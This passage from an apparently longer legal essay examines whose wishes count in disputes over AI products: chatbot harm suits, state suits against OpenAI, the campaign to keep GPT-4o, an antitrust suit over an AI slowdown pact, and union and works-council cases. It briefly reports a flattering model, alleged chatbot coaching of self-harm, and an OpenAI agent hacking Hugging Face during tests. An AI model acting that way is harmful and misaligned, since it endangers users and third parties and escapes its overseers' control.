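The opt-out the states proposed would be a compromise between the two. It would put the burden on people who object, and many would never hear of it. Each person who opted out would also make the search a little less useful to the police, and so to the members who value it. But Clearview already ran such a programme for residents of twelve states by March 2025, so it could offer this one without shutting down. Coleman had said that a nationwide version had no legal claim behind it and was a matter for legislatures. But the ACLU obtained the Illinois version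 through a settlement, and the lawyers now returning to negotiate could ask for one nationwide.

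## Chatbot users on both sides: suits over harm and a suit against slowing AI down

Most of the people in Clearview's database had never used its product, whereas the dispute over chatbots is partly among their users. Some of those who fight hardest to keep a chatbot are people others describe as its victims. Class actions are also rarer in chatbot cases. Parents sue over a child, adults sue over their own injuries, and states sue for their residents, so a satisfied user usually has no class to opt out of and no class settlement to object to.

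### What families have asked judges to order

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, killed himself in April 2025 after months of talking to ChatGPT about suicide. His parents sued its developer, OpenAI, that August. Besides damages, they asked for an order requiring OpenAI to verify every user's age, obtain parental consent for minors and provide parental controls. ChatGPT would have to end any conversation that turned to methods of self-harm, refuse such questions in a way users could not get around, and alert parents when a child expressed suicidal thoughts. The order would also make OpenAI warn users about psychological dependency, stop marketing to minors without safety disclosures, and accept quarterly audits by an independent monitor.

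An adult who likes ChatGPT could still use it under this order, but she would have to prove her age, and the program might cut her off if she were writing a novel about a suicide.

In December 2024, two Texas families sued Character.AI, an app on which people chat with invented characters. They asked the court to take the app offline until the company showed that it had fixed the defects they said had harmed a 17-year-old boy and an 11-year-old girl. That remedy is indivisible, since every user, including adults, would have lost the app. Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son had died in Florida, had already sued to stop the company from harming other children and from training its product on her son's data. Character.AI agreed to settle with the families in January 2026, so no judge decided whether to take the app offline.

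An adult's own suit can also affect many people besides the person who files it. Jacob Irwin, a Wisconsin user, blames ChatGPT's design for harm to his mental health. His *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025) asks for an injunction to protect other users and for safeguards "across all AI products". A court could not order safeguards that broad, because Irwin sued only OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. But an order redesigning ChatGPT would change it for everyone, and, as with the novelist who wants to halt Claude, nobody would have to ask whether he adequately represents the other users.

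Damages could also threaten the product. *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026), a post on the AI lawsuit blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, put the number of injury and state suits against OpenAI at around 80. It argued that no lawyer looking at them would ignore the possibility of bankruptcy.

### How a state sues for its residents

A state can sue without a class or its residents' permission. Consumer protection laws let the attorney general sue in the state's own name for penalties and court orders. A state can also sue as *parens patriae*, Latin for "parent of the country", to protect its people's general welfare. In *Alfred L. Snapp & Son v. Puerto Rico* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court held that such a suit must rest on an interest of the state itself, beyond the claims of particular residents, and that its interest in the health and economic well-being of its population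 is enough.

A resident cannot opt out of a state's suit because the state is the plaintiff and there is no class for her to leave. When the state sues for penalties, she generally keeps her own right to sue, but she cannot opt out of the court's order. Federal antitrust law makes an exception when a state sues for damages on its residents' behalf. The state must notify them, and each can withdraw her claim. A state suing over a chatbot's design has no comparable duty, and it can generally settle without the notice and hearing that Rule 23 requires.

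Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General asserts in the complaint that he may bring common law claims "as the public interest requires" and has wide discretion to decide what that interest is. On 14 October eight more states sued OpenAI in their own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found large identical passages in the eight complaints, which the same lawyers had worked on. All of these states except Arizona have Republican attorneys general (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026).

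The states mainly accuse OpenAI of selling ChatGPT as safe when the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached people to hurt themselves or others. OpenAI replied that it had built age-specific protections that many other AI products lack. The table combines the requests in Florida's complaint with those that Radar Digital's *Eight U.S. states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT risks* (2026) reports for three of the other states. It also includes Florida's later request for a bar on new models, which Reuters reported on 28 September.

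| State | Penalty per violation | Demands concerning users | Demands concerning new models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | Up to $10,000 | Collect no data from under-13s without notice and parental consent; stop misstating the risks | Stop developing new models |
| Iowa | Up to $40,000 | Delete residents' data; collect sensitive data only with age checks and informed consent | Suspend new tests of advanced models until outsiders verify the safeguards |
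| Nebraska | $50,000 | Follow a state law on age checks, parental controls and limits on risky features | None reported |
| Idaho | $5,000 | None reported | Deploy and test advanced models only in secure settings, with independent checks |

A company can meet most of the demands concerning users separately for each user. Iowa's deletion request, as reported, is an exception because it covers all the data OpenAI collected from residents before a ruling, so an Iowan who is happy with the chatbot could lose years of saved conversations. The Facebook settlement avoided this problem by letting users keep their face templates if they expressly agreed, and an Iowa judge could add the same choice.

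The demands concerning new models are indivisible, and granting them would also affect people whom the state does not represent. If an Iowa court suspended tests of advanced models, a subscriber in Ohio would wait longer for the next one, though she cannot vote for Iowa's attorney general. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy association IAPP, says the states filed separately to try their cases before local juries. A local jury may be a fair judge of what OpenAI told Iowans, but its verdict could lead to an order that affects users everywhere.

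Satisfied users have some place in these cases because a judge has to consider what people gain from ChatGPT. Under the test that Florida quotes, a practice is unfair only if it causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Florida argues that the dangers outweigh any benefit of having a chatbot available at all. It also argues, more modestly, that OpenAI could have removed the harmful features and still offered a chatbot. Many satisfied users could accept such a chatbot, unless they like the features that Florida calls harmful.

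### The people who wanted GPT-4o back

GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, was warm and often flattering. In April 2025 the company withdrew an update that had made it too agreeable. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5, and so many users protested that the company restored GPT-4o to paying subscribers within days. Some had come to treat it as a friend or partner, while others preferred its style for creative writing. Users campaigned to save it with the hashtag #keep4o.

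On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so 0.1 percent could mean some 800,000 people. Only subscribers could choose GPT-4o, by picking it from a menu, so its share among them must have been considerably larger. Some of those who picked it may have been content to switch.

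A petition to keep GPT-4o collected about 20,000 signatures, or one for every 40 of the estimated 800,000 people. Signing took a minute and required no proof of having used the model, and many users may not have heard of the petition. The two numbers show that the group was substantial, but not how many of its members would have accepted a safer version.

Irwin's suit was one of seven that users and families filed in November 2025 over GPT-4o. The plaintiffs and the campaigners broadly agreed that the model remembered people, mirrored their feelings and rarely contradicted them. The plaintiffs considered this the defect, while the campaigners wanted to keep the model because of it. OpenAI said it retired the model because of low usage and improvements in newer models. It did not mention the lawsuits, so nobody can say how much they contributed.

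Character.AI's young users lost their product in a similar way. On 29 October 2025 the company apologised to them and announced that it would end open-ended chat for everyone under 18 by 25 November. It had about 20 million monthly users and said that under-18s made up less than a tenth, so by its count the change affected up to two million people. The true number may have been higher, because teenagers could give a false age. Some wrote online that they were losing their only friend, and others were relieved because they had tried to stop and could not. Nobody surveyed them, and people who post about losing an app are not a fair sample of its users.

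No court appears to have heard either group as a party. OpenAI and Character.AI withdrew the products on their own, so users had no proposed order to oppose. Users came closest to being heard in Garcia's case in May 2025, when Judge Anne Conway let Character.AI assert their First Amendment right to receive speech, though she was not ready to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. The Fifth Circuit had similarly relied on a school district to represent students who approved of the drug dogs. But six months after Conway's ruling, Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors, who were among the users whose rights it had invoked.

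### Subscribers who sued to stop a slowdown

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay urging AI companies to jointly slow the improvement of their models. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said they agreed the same day. Six days later four people filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in the federal court in San Francisco. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent all other paying subscribers nationwide.

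The plaintiffs rely on section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that they base their complaint on the executives' public statements and press reports, and that they do not call the safety concerns fake. They want an injunction and triple damages. Levine (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, explains their theory that a subscription includes ongoing improvements, so subscribers overpay if the companies agree to slow those improvements and charge the same price. The plaintiffs concede in the complaint that the agreement has not yet affected the products on sale.

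No judge has certified this class, and the first case conference is set for 23 December. The case may end before certification becomes an issue. In another antitrust suit, brought by ChatGPT users against Microsoft, a federal judge in California refused to send the dispute to arbitration but dismissed the antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*.

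If the case gets that far, the companies could point out that some subscribers welcome a slowdown. This should not defeat the class on the claim for money. Under the Eleventh Circuit's test in the drug wholesalers' case, a class fails if some members benefited from the conduct that harmed others, and a subscriber might say that slower progress made her safer. But a judge in the same San Francisco district declined to follow that reasoning in 2008, in another antitrust case against Abbott, and a feeling of safety is harder to verify than a wholesaler's profits. A member who wants no money from the suit could also leave a damages class.

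The injunction is a harder problem because it would end the agreement for every subscriber, and members of an injunctive class cannot opt out. An author who likes AI training can still license her book after the class wins, but a subscriber who values the slowdown cannot arrange one for herself once the agreement ends.

It is doubtful that she was entitled to keep it under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had agreed not to compete on price and argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to weigh that argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. If the judge in *Buist* follows that ruling, the companies could not defend the agreement just by saying that racing is dangerous, which is the argument this subscriber most wants someone to make. They could still argue that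 common safety standards make the products better, or that they never agreed to slow down, though the second argument might win the case without protecting any slowdown.

The suit accommodates some people who favour slower progress. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs do not object if a company slows down on its own, and do not oppose regulation or a request to Congress for an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements among the companies control its safety. A subscriber who wants the government to set the pace might therefore welcome the suit. It does not serve a subscriber who thinks voluntary cooperation is the only kind available soon. She can point to a July 2026 statement in which senior employees of several companies described intense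 competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and to President Trump's rejection of calls for regulation.

Counting the subscribers who "support a slowdown" would therefore be of little use. A survey would need separate questions about a slowdown required by law, one undertaken by each company alone, and one agreed among rivals. Google, a defendant here, commissioned the survey of authors in the book-scanning case, which showed how little a court can learn from a general question about approval.

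The four plaintiffs could probably represent all subscribers on whether the companies made an illegal agreement, since the answer does not depend on what any subscriber wanted. They would represent them poorly on the wording of an injunction. A broad injunction might stop the companies from sharing safety findings, while a narrow one would only forbid them to agree on the pace of improvement. The Fifth Circuit made the same distinction when it certified the Goose Creek students as a class on liability alone. The judge could do the same here, or invite subscribers who favour the agreement to be heard before deciding on the order.

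### Should a dependent user's wish, or a child's, count for less?

Suits over harm depend partly on the idea that the product itself makes users want to keep it. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports the states' allegation that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and talk to it longer. If that is true, the petition to save GPT-4o is partly evidence that the design worked.

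The philosopher Harry Frankfurt offered a way to judge such wishes in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). An unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to want it, and only the second wish is fully her own. This test depends on what the user thinks of her own habit, not on whether outsiders approve. It would discount the wish to keep using Character.AI among teenagers who had tried to quit, but not the wish of a widower who has thought about his evening conversations with GPT-4o and is glad of them.

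Discounting wishes more widely can become circular, because if wanting the chatbot counts as a symptom of dependency, no user can ever give evidence in its favour. A court would need separate signs of dependency, such as failed attempts to stop, lost sleep or withdrawal from other people. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of its weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. That would be more than a million people, but the share is too small to make dependency a good reason to ignore users in general. The share among GPT-4o's defenders was probably much higher, and OpenAI had an interest in a low figure.

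A dependent user's interests still matter even if a court gives little weight to her wish to keep a chatbot. She may suffer most when it disappears, however she came to depend on it. OpenAI gave GPT-4o's users 15 days' notice. Character.AI gave minors about four weeks, with a daily limit on chat that started at two hours and was to shrink. A court that orders a product withdrawn can account for dependent users' interests by setting a gradual timetable.

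The law already gives children's wishes less weight. Federal privacy law requires a website to get a parent's consent before it knowingly collects personal data from a child under 13, and Florida's request follows that rule. Under Montana's privacy law, as Zweifel-Keegan describes it, a company that uses design features to prolong a minor's use needs the minor's own consent, or a parent's if the law still classes the minor as a child. The states' suits therefore rest in part on a law that lets teenagers consent for themselves.

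Deferring to parents instead of children does not settle the question, because parents disagree with each other. The Texas families asked the court to take Character.AI away from children whose parents allowed it. A day before the eight states sued, a mother and her two children filed a proposed class action on behalf of minors over OpenAI's collection of children's data. A child in such a class probably could not opt out alone, so a parent would have to decide whether to do so. Parental consent and controls, which the Raines requested, suit this disagreement better than a shutdown because each family can decide for itself. But some parents will not pay attention, and some teenagers turn to a chatbot because of problems at home.

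Protecting minors also restricts adults whom OpenAI's software mistakes for teenagers. Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices* quotes OpenAI as saying that it predicts users' ages and gives the more protective version to anyone whose age it is unsure of. In August 2026 OpenAI introduced a separate ChatGPT for Teens, but Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the watchdog group Common Sense Media found some of its protections did not work as intended. The group urged OpenAI to keep teenagers off the chatbot until it had a safe product for them.

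### Harm to people who never used the product

A user can accept risks only for herself. One suit alleges that the gunman who attacked Florida State University in April 2025 learned from ChatGPT when the student union was busiest. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that one of its AI agents had hacked into the company Hugging Face. The following month the Iowa Attorney General and 14 others told OpenAI to stop the tests that had led to the hack until it could show it could run them in a controlled way. Even if all of ChatGPT's users had opposed such a halt, that would not have mattered to Hugging Face, which had never agreed to the risk.

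This argument is strong against a user who claims a veto, but her preferences are still relevant. Judges regularly weigh a product's benefits against its dangers to strangers, and Florida's claim that OpenAI designed ChatGPT defectively depends on such a comparison. Courts respond to pedestrian deaths by requiring safer cars. Users can also give useful evidence about which safeguards would spoil the product and which they would hardly notice. The argument is weakest where a complaint combines harms to users with harms to bystanders, because a fear of mass shootings has no bearing on whether a lonely adult may keep a flattering chatbot. A judge can address the two kinds of harm in separate orders.

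By the same principle, if admirers of GPT-4o cannot accept a danger on behalf of strangers, neither can the subscribers in *Buist*, who pay for Claude or Gemini and want faster models. Any risk from faster progress would fall on everyone, including people with no subscription, who would not be in the class. The plaintiffs' best answer is that their suit concerns only whether rivals made an illegal agreement, and that Congress can still slow AI down for everyone's sake.

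An attorney general has an advantage here because she represents bystanders as well as users and has to weigh their interests against each other. But she owes that duty only to people in her state. Iowa's suit could delay a model for the whole world, and only Iowans could vote its attorney general out over the delay.

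## Unions and works councils: the Fortnite voice and the office chatbot

An Iowan who doesn't want her chatbot restricted can vote against her attorney general at the next election. An American worker whose union restricts an AI tool can usually do more, because she can vote for the union's officers and often on the contract itself. But she has less freedom to make her own arrangements, because once most of her colleagues have chosen a union, the employer may not bargain with anyone else about pay and working conditions, including her. Lawyers call this exclusive representation, and four Supreme Court decisions show its scope.

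### How far a majority can bind a worker

The J.I. Case company made farm machinery in Rock Island, Illinois. From 1937 it offered its workers individual one-year contracts, and about three-quarters of them signed. When the workers chose a union, the company refused to bargain over anything in those contracts until they ran out. In *J.I. Case Co. v. NLRB* (1944), the Supreme Court ruled that private contracts could not delay or limit collective bargaining, even if the workers had signed them freely. Justice Robert Jackson accepted that some workers might do better alone, and wrote that they could vote against having a union, "but the majority rules".

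The justices allowed for a union contract that sets minimum terms and lets workers negotiate better ones. Hollywood contracts work this way, so a film star can earn far more than the union minimum but cannot agree to less.

*Emporium Capwell* (1975) concerned a minority inside a union. Black employees of a San Francisco department store believed it discriminated in promotions. Their union began pursuing complaints one by one under the contract, but several of them thought this too slow and wanted to discuss the problem as a whole with the company's president. They picketed the store and urged customers to stay away, and the store fired two of them. Eight of the nine justices held that labour law did not protect the two men, because they had tried to bargain separately from the union. Thurgood Marshall, who had founded the legal organisation whose school desegregation suits Derrick Bell would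 criticise a year later, wrote the opinion. He reasoned that if each group could bargain for itself, the employer could play the groups off against one another. The employees could still sue under civil rights law.

The other two decisions concern what a union owes the people it binds. The Brotherhood of Locomotive Firemen and Enginemen barred Black workers from membership but bargained for every fireman on the Louisville & Nashville Railroad. It negotiated an agreement that limited the jobs open to Black firemen, and Bester Steele lost a desirable post to white men with less seniority. In *Steele v. Louisville & Nashville Railroad* (1944), the Court held that a union must represent everyone in the unit "fairly, impartially, and in good faith". The Court did not require the Brotherhood to admit Steele, so he still had no vote in the union.

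*Ford Motor Co. v. Huffman* (1953) shows how much freedom this leaves unions. Ford and the car workers' union agreed that military service before joining Ford would count towards a worker's seniority. Huffman, who had gone to war after Ford hired him, fell behind some later recruits and sued on behalf of himself and others in his position. The Court ruled against him, saying that a union must have "a wide range of reasonableness" and could not be expected to satisfy everyone.

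A class action judge has to look for conflicts among members before binding them, but no judge does this for a union. A worker who thinks her union has traded away her interests must sue afterwards and show that it acted arbitrarily, discriminatorily or in bad faith. If the union merely put other members' interests ahead of hers, she will almost certainly lose.

### The voice of Darth Vader

In May 2025 Epic Games gave its video game Fortnite a Darth Vader character that could talk with players. The character's voice imitated James Earl Jones, who played Vader in the Star Wars films and died in September 2024. Jones had agreed to let the voice-cloning company Respeecher use his archived recordings, according to Carcasole's *SAG-AFTRA Files Unfair Labor Practice Charge Over AI Darth Vader In Fortnite*. His estate supported the Fortnite project.

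Jones's union, SAG-AFTRA, objected anyway. It represents about 160,000 actors, announcers and other performers, and had been on strike since July 2024 against a group of video game companies, mainly over AI. One of them was Llama Productions, an Epic subsidiary that hires Fortnite's voice actors. On 19 May the union complained to the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces labour law. SAG-AFTRA's *Charge Against Employer* (2025) accuses Llama of using AI-generated voices to replace the work of union-covered performers without notifying the union or offering to bargain.

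The charge is one sentence long and cites no precedents, but two Supreme Court decisions help explain the argument. *NLRB v. Katz* (1962) held that an employer who changes working conditions on its own, on a subject it must bargain over, has in effect refused to bargain, even without a bad motive. *Fibreboard* (1964) held that replacing union maintenance workers with a contractor's employees, who did the same work in the same plant, was a subject the employer had to bargain over. The union's case depends on treating the software like the contractor in *Fibreboard*.

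In its public statement, SAG-AFTRA celebrated the right of members and their estates to control digital replicas. The union did not ask Epic to abandon the technology, but it wanted to bargain over uses that replaced other members, including the actors who had matched Vader's rhythm and tone in earlier games. The law firm Proskauer's *SAG-AFTRA Strikes Back* likewise treats the dispute as mainly about the process rather than the technology.

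Newsday reported that Epic did not immediately comment. The company could argue that Jones had consented, or that no performer had lost work because no actor could have talked live with millions of players.

The first defence is weak because Jones could agree to have his own voice copied but not to another actor losing a job. *J.I. Case* supports the union only by analogy, since Jones's licence was not an employment contract and his estate is not an employee. The second defence is stronger because a human sound-alike used to record a few hundred lines, whereas a Vader who answers any question from any player is arguably a new kind of product. *Fibreboard*, by contrast, concerned the same work done by different people.

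The union represented both Jones and the sound-alikes, and their interests conflicted. It resolved this by defending his right to license his voice and their right to have someone negotiate about the effects. *Huffman* gives the union ample freedom to do that, and would probably also have allowed it to say nothing and leave the sound-alikes to fend for themselves.

A win for the union might not have removed Vader for good. The NLRB can order an employer to bargain and sometimes to undo the change in the meantime, which would have switched the voice off for every player. But the duty to bargain does not require either side to give way, so the sound-alikes might have gained some money from the talks but not a veto. If the talks had reached a genuine deadlock, Epic could generally have brought Vader back on the terms it had last offered.

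There appears to have been no public ruling on the charge. For most of 2025 the NLRB had too few members to decide cases, although its regional offices still investigated charges. In April 2026 Epic introduced Conversations, a feature that builds on the Vader technology and lets people who design their own Fortnite worlds add AI characters that talk to players.

### How performers voted on AI

The performers' contracts with studios and game companies do go to a vote. The 2023 film and television contract followed a strike of almost four months in which AI was a central issue. It required a studio to get a performer's consent before making or using a digital replica of her, to describe the intended use, and to pay her. A studio planning to use a "synthetic performer", an AI-generated character that does not copy a particular actor, had to notify the union and give it a chance to bargain.

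The union's board approved the deal with 86 percent of the vote (Fortune, 2023), but some members thought the AI terms were far too weak. The actor Matthew Modine, a board member who voted against the deal, warned that consent could amount to surrender. Critics also pointed out that a studio could hire whoever agreed to be copied. In December 2023, about 78 percent of those who voted approved the contract, on a turnout of about 38 percent. The actor Ethan Embry said he had expected fewer yes votes, given the loud complaints on social media.

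The ballot covered pay, streaming bonuses and other terms, so members could not accept the money and reject the AI terms. Rejection would have sent negotiators back to the table and might have led to a new strike, when the union had already let everyone return to work a month earlier. Members with serious doubts about AI therefore had good reason to vote yes, and the share who disliked the AI terms may have been far larger than the 22 percent who voted no.

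In September 2023 about 98 percent of voting members of the performers' union authorised a strike against video game companies, on a turnout of about 27 percent. The strike began the following July and lasted almost eleven months. In July 2025 about 95 percent of voters approved the contract that ended it. The contract requires consent and disclosure for digital replicas and lets performers suspend their consent to new material while the union is on strike.

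The 2026 film and television contract passed with much less argument. More than 90 percent of voters approved it, on a turnout of about 19 percent, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Actors union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (2026). It runs for four years instead of the usual three, so members will wait longer for their next vote. By the time of the 2026 vote, the studios' interest in synthetic performers had become publicly controversial, after a company promoted an AI-generated actress called Tilly Norwood. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* reports that the studios agreed to use union actors "overwhelmingly". A producer who wants a synthetic performer must show that it would bring "significant additional value", a phrase the contract does not define.

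The 2026 contract had a higher approval rate than the 2023 contract, but a much smaller share of eligible members voted for or against it. In 2026, 91.42 percent of voters approved the contract on a turnout of 19.25 percent, so fewer than 18 percent of eligible members voted yes and fewer than 2 percent voted no. In 2023, about 30 percent of eligible members voted yes and about 8 percent voted no.

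Silence is slightly easier to interpret here than in a class action, because every member has chosen to join the union and knows that it negotiates contracts. But many members seldom work under those contracts. During the 2023 strike, the union often said that only about one member in seven earned enough from acting to qualify for its health plan. Members who rarely act have less reason to vote, and when they do, they help set terms for people who act for a living.

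### Performers who wanted to be copied

An actor who wanted to license a replica of herself could do so throughout this period. None of the three contracts bans replicas. The union set the conditions, and each performer decided whether to accept the work.

The union also made deals with AI companies. One, in January 2024, allowed Replica Studios to license members' voices for video games. Another, that August, allowed members to offer their voices for audio advertisements through Narrativ. Each performer could set her own price at or above the union minimum and could refuse any advertisement.

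The Replica deal annoyed some of the people it was meant to help. The union said that affected members of the voice acting community had approved it. Steve Blum, a prolific video game actor, replied publicly that nobody he knew of had approved it. There had been no general ballot. Members who never signed up with Replica had no obligation to it, but Blum's complaint was still reasonable, since cheap licensed voices could reduce demand for actors who refused to be copied.

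A performer who finds the union's terms too restrictive can resign and, where the law still allows unions to charge non-members, pay a reduced fee. She may then take non-union jobs, including replica work on terms the union would reject, without facing union discipline. But the union contract still governs any union production that hires her, and she can no longer vote on it.

### Hamburg: staff who paid for their own chatbot

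In Germany, a works council exists alongside any union, and employees elect it every four years. The employer needs the council's agreement to act on the subjects listed in section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, which include workplace conduct rules, technical devices that can monitor employees, and health protection. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board with members from both sides and a neutral chair decides.

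The works council of a global medical technology manufacturer relied on all three when the company told its staff that they could use ChatGPT. Fingerle and Schubert (2024) report that use was voluntary and that employees had to use and pay for private accounts. The company published guidelines on its intranet. The council asked the Hamburg Labour Court for an urgent order requiring the company to prohibit staff from using ChatGPT and similar tools and to take the guidelines down.

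The court refused on 16 January 2024. Employment Law Worldview's *Does permitting the use of AI in employment call the works council* describes the decision as one of the first on the subject. The court held that the guidelines concerned how employees did their work, which an employer may decide alone, and not how they behaved towards one another. It also found no monitoring. The law firm Bird & Bird explains that employees used the tool voluntarily and only through a web browser. Their accounts were private, so the employer could not see what they typed. The council also had not shown a specific danger to health.

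Any employee who paid for a ChatGPT subscription out of her own salary must have wanted to use it, which is better evidence of a preference than most surveys provide. The court did not know how many such employees there were, and it did not need to know. The company's scheme allowed more individual choice, because employees who disliked AI could already decline to use it, while an order in the council's favour would have stopped all the subscribers from using ChatGPT at work.

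The scheme was unfair to staff who could not afford a subscription, since they had to do without and nothing prevented managers from coming to expect the output of those who had one. The decision also depends heavily on the accounts being private. If the employer had bought the licences, it would probably have been able to see records of use, and the council could then have claimed a say over monitoring. This gives companies a reason to let employees use their own accounts, which is not the best way to protect company data.

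A later German ruling takes a broader view of AI but still limits what a council can block. A railway company planned to merge departments and introduce AI and other new software, which would lead to dismissals and transfers. In its decision of 31 August 2026, quoted by Albrecht (2026) in *Klare Grenzen für die Schlichtung bei KI- und Digitalisierungs-Umbau im Betrieb*, the Cologne Regional Labour Court thought the planned systems would probably give the council a right of co-determination under section 87. But it refused to let a conciliation board decide on the software while the two sides were still negotiating over the reorganisation.

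They reasoned that the board has different powers over the two subjects. It can only mediate over a reorganisation, which the employer may ultimately carry out without the council's consent, but it can impose a decision on monitoring software. If one board handled both against the will of either side, the council could use the software dispute to block the reorganisation, or the employer could use it to push the reorganisation through early. The council may demand to be told about the AI systems and to discuss them now, but it must wait to exercise its binding say over them.

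### France: suspended until the council has spoken

French works councils (*comités sociaux et économiques*) have a weaker right but have used it more effectively. In a company with at least 50 employees, management must inform the council and ask its opinion before introducing new technology. Management may go ahead despite a negative opinion, but if it skips the consultation, a judge in urgent proceedings can suspend the tool.

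On 14 February 2025, a judge in Nanterre, outside Paris, suspended several applications that included AI, which a company wanted to test, until the company finished consulting its works council. According to Semaine sociale Lamy (2025), a labour law weekly, the council had repeatedly asked for a consultation. Management eventually opened one after the council sued, but let staff start using the tools before it ended. The company said that it was only experimenting. The judge ruled that this was a first stage of deployment, because all the employees concerned were already using the tools, at least in part. The judge also set a penalty of €1,000 a day for violations and awarded the council €5,000 in provisional damages. The law firm CMS's *Quand le CSE stoppe le déploiement de l'IA* presents the ruling as a reminder that the ordinary duty to consult also applies to AI.

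Other French judges have since decided similar disputes, with mixed results.

| Court and date | Tool | How staff used it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Créteil, July 2025 | Writing, summary and transcription tools at a trade press publisher | Management encouraged it | Suspended |
| Paris, September 2025 | MedIAGen, a secure gateway to generative AI at France Télévisions | Optional, about 800 users | Suspended |
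| Paris, September 2025 | Raiponse, a chatbot for personnel questions at France Télévisions | Optional, in service for 1,500 staff | Left running |
| Nanterre, January 2026 | Skills software at CS Group, an IT company | Managers called adoption "inevitable" | Suspended |
| Paris, February 2026 | Microsoft's Copilot 365 | Volunteers in a four-month trial | Left running |
| Paris Court of Appeal, May 2026 | ChatGPT and an in-house editorial assistant at a specialist media company | Some staff had already used AI on their own | Suspended |

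The France Télévisions case included some evidence of what employees wanted. The public broadcaster had noticed more and more staff visiting outside AI sites from work computers, so it built MedIAGen to give them access without exposing company data. Tribunal judiciaire de Paris (2025) accepted that use might be optional and that AI could save employees time. But the court said the technology could also reduce their autonomy or intensify their work, and that management had never consulted the central works council about this tool. It ordered the company to consult the council and to suspend the roll-out until it had, with a penalty of €1,500 a day.

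The judge treated the 800 users as a reason to suspend because they showed how far the project had gone without the council. The number also suggests that many people found the tool useful. If the order made them stop, some probably returned to the outside sites that the broadcaster was trying to keep them off. Neither the 800 nor the rising traffic shows what most employees thought, and some of the 800 may have tried the tool only once. The judge could have enforced the duty by freezing only the expansion and letting existing users keep their access, and the order can be read that way.

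The same judge did not restrain Raiponse. The council had given its opinion on the first version in 2022, and the new version mainly covered more subjects and gave fuller answers. The council feared that a wrong answer might lead an employee to give up a legal right. The judge noted that the old version had answered only about 85 percent of questions correctly, so the risk was not new.

Voluntary use helped the employer in the Copilot case. The judge held that a short trial with volunteers was not yet a decision to deploy the tool, and that higher productivity was not in itself a danger to health. The council had relied on the duty to consult about major changes to working conditions, not the separate duty to consult about new technology. CMS's *Copilot 365 n’est pas un projet important* argues that a claim under the new-technology duty would also have failed, because the tool had no identifiable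 effect on anyone's work. The France Télévisions judge had required only that the technology might affect employees. French courts have not settled which reading is right.

In May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal rejected one argument based on what employees want, holding that their earlier use of AI on their own initiative did not remove the duty to consult the works council (Flichy Grangé, *Consultation with the Workers' Council before introducing AI technologies into the company*, 2026). This is sensible, since a journalist who asks ChatGPT for a headline has not agreed that her employer may reorganise the newsroom around it. But French law does not require a council to consult employees before it sues, so it may stop her using a tool she likes without asking her.

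### From optional to compulsory

CS Group said its staff were free to ignore the new software, as they had been with the old. Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre (2026) found otherwise, based on the minutes of a meeting between management and the central works council. The minutes recorded that managers would encourage their teams to fill in their skills profiles, and that the company would use the data in annual reviews and to assign people to projects. The previous software had covered only two business units and was not used in those reviews. An employee could perhaps refuse to fill in her profile, but she would then be harder to find when a manager was staffing a good project.

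At two subsidiaries of the trade press publisher Infopro Digital, elected representatives from five unions unanimously demanded a consultation. In a statement, SNJ's *Le tribunal dit stop au déploiement de l'Intelligence artificielle générative*, they complain that management had urged journalists and sales staff to use AI without any training. On 15 July 2025 the Créteil court ordered the AI tools suspended until the consultation ended. CMS's *L’IA suspendue* notes that the court let the company's working groups on AI continue.

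Experts appointed for the councils spent two months studying the project that autumn. According to SNJ-CGT (2025), a journalists' union, their reports deepened the representatives' concerns. By May 2026 the representatives were complaining that AI use had begun as optional and become compulsory, without any framework, while the company planned redundancies. SNJ-CGT (2026) published their statement, which called all staff to a general meeting. These accounts come from one side of a bitter dispute, but they are consistent with how the right works, since the council could delay the tools and commission experts, but management could then do much as it had intended.

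Unanimity among representatives from five unions is fairly strong evidence that the staff wanted a consultation, but weaker evidence that they wanted the tools switched off. A transcription program saves a journalist hours of typing, and some of the staff who voted for the representatives may have missed it, though nobody published a count of how many did.

### A vote or a right to leave

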